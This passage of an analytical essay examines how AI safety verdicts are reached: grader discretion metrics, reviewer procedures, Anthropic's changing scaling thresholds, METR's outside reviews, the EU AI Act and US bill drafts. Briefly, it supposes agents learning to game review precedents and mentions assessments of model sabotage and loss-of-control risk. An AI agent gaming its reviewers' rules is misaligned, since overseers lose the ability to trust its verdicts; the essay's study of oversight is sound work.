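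Some of this consistency came from requiring less of the answers. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new version only required them not to "promote or condone" it. An answer that never mentions torture clearly passes the new rule but arguably fails the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but an assessor should still check whether making a safety rule clearer has also removed a requirement.

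#### Measuring how graders use their discretion

A grader often has to apply several criteria that point in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied this using two collections of paired chatbot answers, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured. They then calculated several measures:

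- **Arbitrariness** is how often a grader rejects an answer that at least one principle favours and none opposes.
- **Supremacy** is how often a grader sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. If helpfulness and avoiding harm conflict in 50 pairs and the grader chooses the less harmful answer in 40, avoiding harm has a supremacy of 80 per cent over helpfulness.
- **Discrepancy** is the share of pairs of principles that two graders rank in opposite orders.

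Human arbitrariness was 28.9 per cent in one collection and between 14 and 20 per cent in the other. These figures are uncertain because the researchers chose the principles themselves, neither collection came with a full list of the principles its creators had used, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what the principles favoured. When GPT-4o acted as a grader, its arbitrariness was below 1 per cent because its grades mostly agreed with its own judgments of what the principles favoured.

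Testing a grader on only one kind of case can give a misleading discrepancy figure. DeepSeek-V3 ranked 16 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from the human graders in one collection, but 53 per cent in the other. An assessor could use the same measure to check whether two reviewers differ in how they weigh finishing a task against asking permission first.

#### Judging safety research

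Models do worse still when they have to judge quality without a clear criterion. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, these results correspond to kappas of about 0.2 and 0.54.

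Random guessing on the 92 pairs would do as well as the best model about one time in 25, so even the model's small advantage over chance is uncertain. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, where two scored near chance and one below it.

By contrast, ExploitGym's two model judges agreed on whether an attack had used a particular flaw in 94 per cent of runs. An assessor may therefore be able to leave narrow factual questions to models, but should be reluctant to let them decide whether a developer's safety plan is good.

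### Working methods and their costs

When assessors disagree, they should first check whether they saw the same evidence. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the inspectors had collected different information, and the rest because they had interpreted the standards differently. Reviewers can often resolve differences in information by comparing notes, but they need better guidance to interpret the standards consistently.

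A short list of factors, such as whether the agent asked before acting, makes it easier to see where reviewers differ, and reviewers can apply it in only a few minutes per run. The list doesn't settle how much each factor counts, and if it grows to 50, reviewers will start picking among them, as the American inspectors did.

Anchor cases are past runs with agreed verdicts, which reviewers use for comparison. The examples in CAISI's rubric serve a similar purpose. An assessor could also mix anchor cases into ordinary work to check whether reviewers have become stricter or more lenient. If five experts spend an hour on each of 30 cases, preparing the set takes 150 hours, plus any time spent resolving disagreements. The assessor will also need new cases when agents behave in new ways.

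With double scoring, two reviewers judge each run independently, and a more senior reviewer decides the runs they disagree on. If an assessor has 200 doubtful runs that take half an hour each, scoring them once takes 100 hours and scoring them twice takes 200. If the reviewers disagree on 15 per cent of runs and the senior reviewer spends an hour on each of those, the total is 230 hours. Double scoring a random fifth of the runs would bring the total to 126 hours. This sample is large enough for a rough estimate of how often reviewers disagree, but it leaves most of the inconsistent verdicts uncorrected.

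Reviewers should record their scores before they talk, because a confident colleague can otherwise persuade the others to agree without improving anyone's judgment. Averaging scores can also hide disagreement. Under CAISI's method, confidence scores of 9, 5 and 1 give the same result as three 5s. An assessor should send the first set to a person even if it accepts the second.

Written reasons let others check a verdict, but they can take a lot of time. Australian inspectors originally had to justify each of their 31 ratings in writing, and their reports often ran to more than 50 typed pages. From 1990 they grouped the reasons under seven objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages. CAISI's model reviewers must justify each score and cite the relevant messages in the transcript, so a person can quickly find the evidence. Passes also need at least a brief reason, because a pass without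 one may mean only that nobody looked, as it often did in American nursing homes.

A review panel can correct individual verdicts and settle questions that keep dividing reviewers. Australia's Standards Review Panel saw the inspectors' worksheets whenever a home appealed against enforcement. But appeals delay decisions. Developers will also appeal only against failures, so a panel that hears only appeals can overturn wrongful failures but not wrongful passes, and may gradually make the standard more lenient. Britain's tax panel has the opposite problem, because the tax authority chooses which cases the panel hears. The assessor can reduce the bias towards leniency by also sending the panel a random sample of passes.

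### Precedents that turn into rules

Publishing past verdicts helps developers predict future ones and helps reviewers treat similar runs alike. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes research that gives AI models past decisions to guide their judgments in new cases. But a bad precedent can spread much faster among models than among judges. Buyl and colleagues point out that courts develop precedents gradually, which leaves time for review, whereas a deployed model can repeat the same judgment millions of times. An assessor that adds a precedent to its grader's instructions should first rescore some old runs to see which verdicts change.

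Precedents can also slowly turn a standard into a set of rules, as in the example of the "habitable" flat. Suppose an assessor fails an agent that submits a police tip without permission, but passes one that books a table at its user's request and another that files a complaint with the local council because the user mentioned the problem earlier in the conversation. After several similar verdicts, reviewers may check only whether the user had mentioned the subject, because that is quicker than asking what a reasonable principal would have authorised. A developer can then game this unwritten rule by having its agent start every session with a long list of subjects for the user to confirm.

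John Braithwaite's combination of binding principles and non-binding rules could limit the damage. The assessor can publish each precedent with its purpose, and let reviewers depart from the precedent if they explain in writing why a new case is different. This makes decisions somewhat less predictable for developers, so the assessor should count the departures and replace any precedent that reviewers often reject. The assessor should also have people who haven't seen the precedents judge a sample of recent runs. If they fail many runs that would pass under the precedents, developers or their agents have probably learned to game the precedents.

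## Deciding who applies the criteria

A precise rule restricts the assessor as well as the developer. Once an assessor has published a host list, it can't easily fail a developer it dislikes or pass one it wants to please, because anyone with the connection log can check the verdict. But this protection disappears if the assessor can rewrite the list or withhold the log, and a developer that assesses its own models can often do both.

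### Anthropic's if-then thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined (Anthropic, 2026).

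Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold under these rule-like commitments, and it could also amend the policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives reasons for this change, mainly that dangerous users were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. These reasons may be good, but the evaluation deadline didn't bind Anthropic, because the company could extend it after missing it.

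The hardest threshold to judge was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

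Version 3.0 also dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but moved stronger measures, such as security against state-backed hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals. It would still delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. For example, it would do so if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind and couldn't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, but Anthropic itself would judge both the evidence and the argument.

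### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". The next thresholds would have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, potentially for years. Employees knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company.

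Karnofsky expected a pause to do little public good, because the evidence would probably be ambiguous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist, and that its competitors would carry on.

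Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His worry is realistic, though, because experienced auditors with a similar incentive did interpret accounting standards in their clients' favour. He also says the old policy succeeded in getting many departments to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He argues that when the people implementing a requirement find it unreasonable, they may try to meet its letter and not its spirit.

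Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as it began to constrain the company. A commitment to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, so the pressure Karnofsky describes may show that the commitment was working. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks whether Anthropic benefited from people who had relied on its earlier commitments. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy would prevent the company from backing out later.

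From its second version, the old policy had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't meet its own requirements:

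- It could pause and fall behind.
- It could use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the last, but they expect that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report will provoke less reaction than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework".

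Karnofsky's account is a good argument against letting a company decide whether it has crossed a threshold when the consequences for the company would be so severe. Anthropic responded by making those consequences less severe. It could instead have asked somebody else to decide, though that person would still have depended on Anthropic for most of the evidence. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he doesn't believe voluntary policies can keep the risk low.

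### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic (2026) still listed its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, as its current policy on 2 December 2026. Under that policy, Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

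Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together used to produce a ninefold increase each year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold increase. Somebody has to estimate the old rate, the new rate and how much of the difference comes from automation, so applying the threshold takes judgment even though it is a precise number.

In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk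 Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic explains that it based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

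This somewhat supports Karnofsky. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it without waiting for proof from a current model. But the declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, so it is weak evidence of how candid the company would be if more were at stake. The declaration also appeared in a prospectus, where companies can be liable for misleading investors, so securities law may partly explain Anthropic's candor.

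The declaration also leaves Anthropic's obligations open to dispute. Its policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it meets the research threshold. But the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met that threshold. The company as a whole may therefore have met the threshold without any current model triggering the review.

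Anthropic has commissioned reviews anyway, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, has been able to demand one. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer is the employee in charge of the policy, and the job includes interpreting it.

### How other companies word their thresholds

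OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | Threshold | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | How useful such an assistant would be |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What counts as superhuman, or as a generation |
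| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | What counts as substantial |
| Anthropic | Models could replace its researchers, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The old rate, the new rate and the cause |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would fall far short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind gives the factor of two only as an example, so it could argue that an estimate of 2.1 was not yet substantial.

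All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision closely resembles Anthropic's old escape clause.

### Grading the frameworks

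SaferAI, a French non-profit, has graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 published criteria, which cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for managing them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. SaferAI found that most companies had not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. The grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

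SaferAI's grades depend mainly on what companies have written down, so a company could raise its grade considerably without hiring anyone or changing a model. SaferAI estimated that a framework combining the best existing practice from all 12 companies would score 52 per cent. A company with a score of 20 per cent could get much closer to that by copying its competitors' best paragraphs. It could also add a pause threshold that it didn't expect to reach for years, and remove the threshold when a model got close.

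The grades still have some use. Employees and journalists can hold a company to a written promise, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. However, Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a reader comparing companies has to check which of each company's documents are legally enforceable.

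SaferAI could make redrafting less rewarding by giving a separate mark for evidence that a company has kept its promises. A company that promises outside review, for example, would earn this mark only when it published a review. SaferAI could also show how each framework has changed, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw a promise after being graded on it.

### Outside evaluators and the developer's right of review

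An outside evaluator has less reason to want a model to pass, but it may still depend on the developer. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that disliked a verdict could offer less access next time. METR was able to assess several DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement because anyone can download them.

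Evaluators who get access to a developer's models also have to keep information about them confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects the developer's secrets but makes METR's judgments harder to check, because most of its staff can't review them.

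Developers' rights over what METR publishes have varied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms of METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August report also differed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had the more restrictive terms.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What METR told readers |
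|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Which redactions mattered to METR's conclusions |

A veto can mislead readers even if the developer doesn't edit the reviews that are published. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones, readers will see one critical review in seven (14 per cent) instead of four in ten (40 per cent). METR's right to disclose redactions in the November review is therefore valuable, and evaluators should also insist on the right to disclose that a developer has blocked a review.

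METR has used its discretion to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to be good evidence. Together with the November review, this suggests that METR doesn't automatically approve what it reads, though outsiders can judge it only by the reviews they can see.

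In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and explains that independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. More access should make METR's verdicts better informed, but it won't help the public check them if the evidence stays private. Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, although the trust must approve them.

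In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people plan to "verify" and "audit" safety before anyone has settled how to measure it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Financial auditors have established methods, but evaluators estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system have few. If evaluators publish their evidence, other researchers can find mistakes and gradually agree on methods. Some evidence has to stay secret, such as details that would help someone make a weapon. A second evaluator could review that evidence independently, and both could publish their verdicts.

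### The EU's bright line and its open duties

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed numerical threshold to trigger open-ended duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the Commission doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is before the duties apply.

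A developer might try to avoid the duties by staying just below the threshold, or by using methods that get more capability from less computing. To address this, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or effects are equivalent. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a presumption that either side can challenge, which makes it less predictable than a fixed cutoff but harder to evade.

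Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply. The code is worded much more openly than the compute threshold. A developer that signs it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. On paper, this is similar to the discretion Anthropic gives itself.

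The Commission, by contrast, can question the developer's answer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30 per cent of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. Smaller developers therefore have more to fear from an unpredictable judgment.

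The EU's courts limit the Commission's discretion too. A developer can challenge a fine, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. As with other appeals, though, developers will challenge only harsh decisions. The Commission could open lenient decisions to criticism by publishing its reasons when it closes an investigation without acting.

### The American proposals of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the US government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).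 Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a standard, but under the draft the government would have to prove to judges that the standard is met before it could act. This would make it hard for officials to block a model for political reasons. It would also do little to restrain developers, because the evidence will probably fall in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high.

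METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own threshold, yet judged the catastrophic risk they posed to be low. The danger would come mainly from later models, which might improve faster than anyone could test them. A court would probably not call this danger imminent, so the government would have to wait until the models existed before it could act. If evaluators needed no licence, a developer might also look for a lenient one.

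In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and that it let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The length of the wait would be a clear rule, but someone would have to decide whether a model was "much stronger". If the developer decided, it could avoid the wait by releasing four modest improvements instead of one large one. An outside assessor could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, as courts do when they treat a series of steps as a whole.

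### Where discretion goes unchecked

Each kind of assessor leaves different gaps, depending on the form of the criterion.

| Who decides | Under a precise rule | Under an open standard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Outsiders can spot a breach, unless the developer amends the rule or withholds the data | Outsiders can check very little if the evidence is private |
| An evaluator whose work the developer can block | Outsiders can repeat the calculation if they get the data | Readers have only the evaluator's reputation, based on the reviews that appeared |
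| A public authority | Courts can enforce the rule, but developers can exploit its gaps | Courts can review decisions, though mostly those that developers dislike |

A developer faces the fewest checks when it applies an open-ended standard to its own model using private evidence. A more precise standard would not help much if the developer could still amend it, as the history of Anthropic's thresholds shows. To bind itself, a developer could promise that any relaxation of its policy would apply only to models whose training began at least six months after the change. It would then have to announce the change before knowing exactly which of its models would benefit.

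Having an outside evaluator apply the same open standard is an improvement only if the developer can't veto the result and someone else can examine the evidence. A public authority has the strongest case for using an open standard, because it can demand evidence and has to defend its decisions in court, but it must be able to act before harm is certain. Under the October draft, American courts would closely examine the government's judgment, while a developer could keep relying on its own judgment until the government had proved that a catastrophe was imminent.
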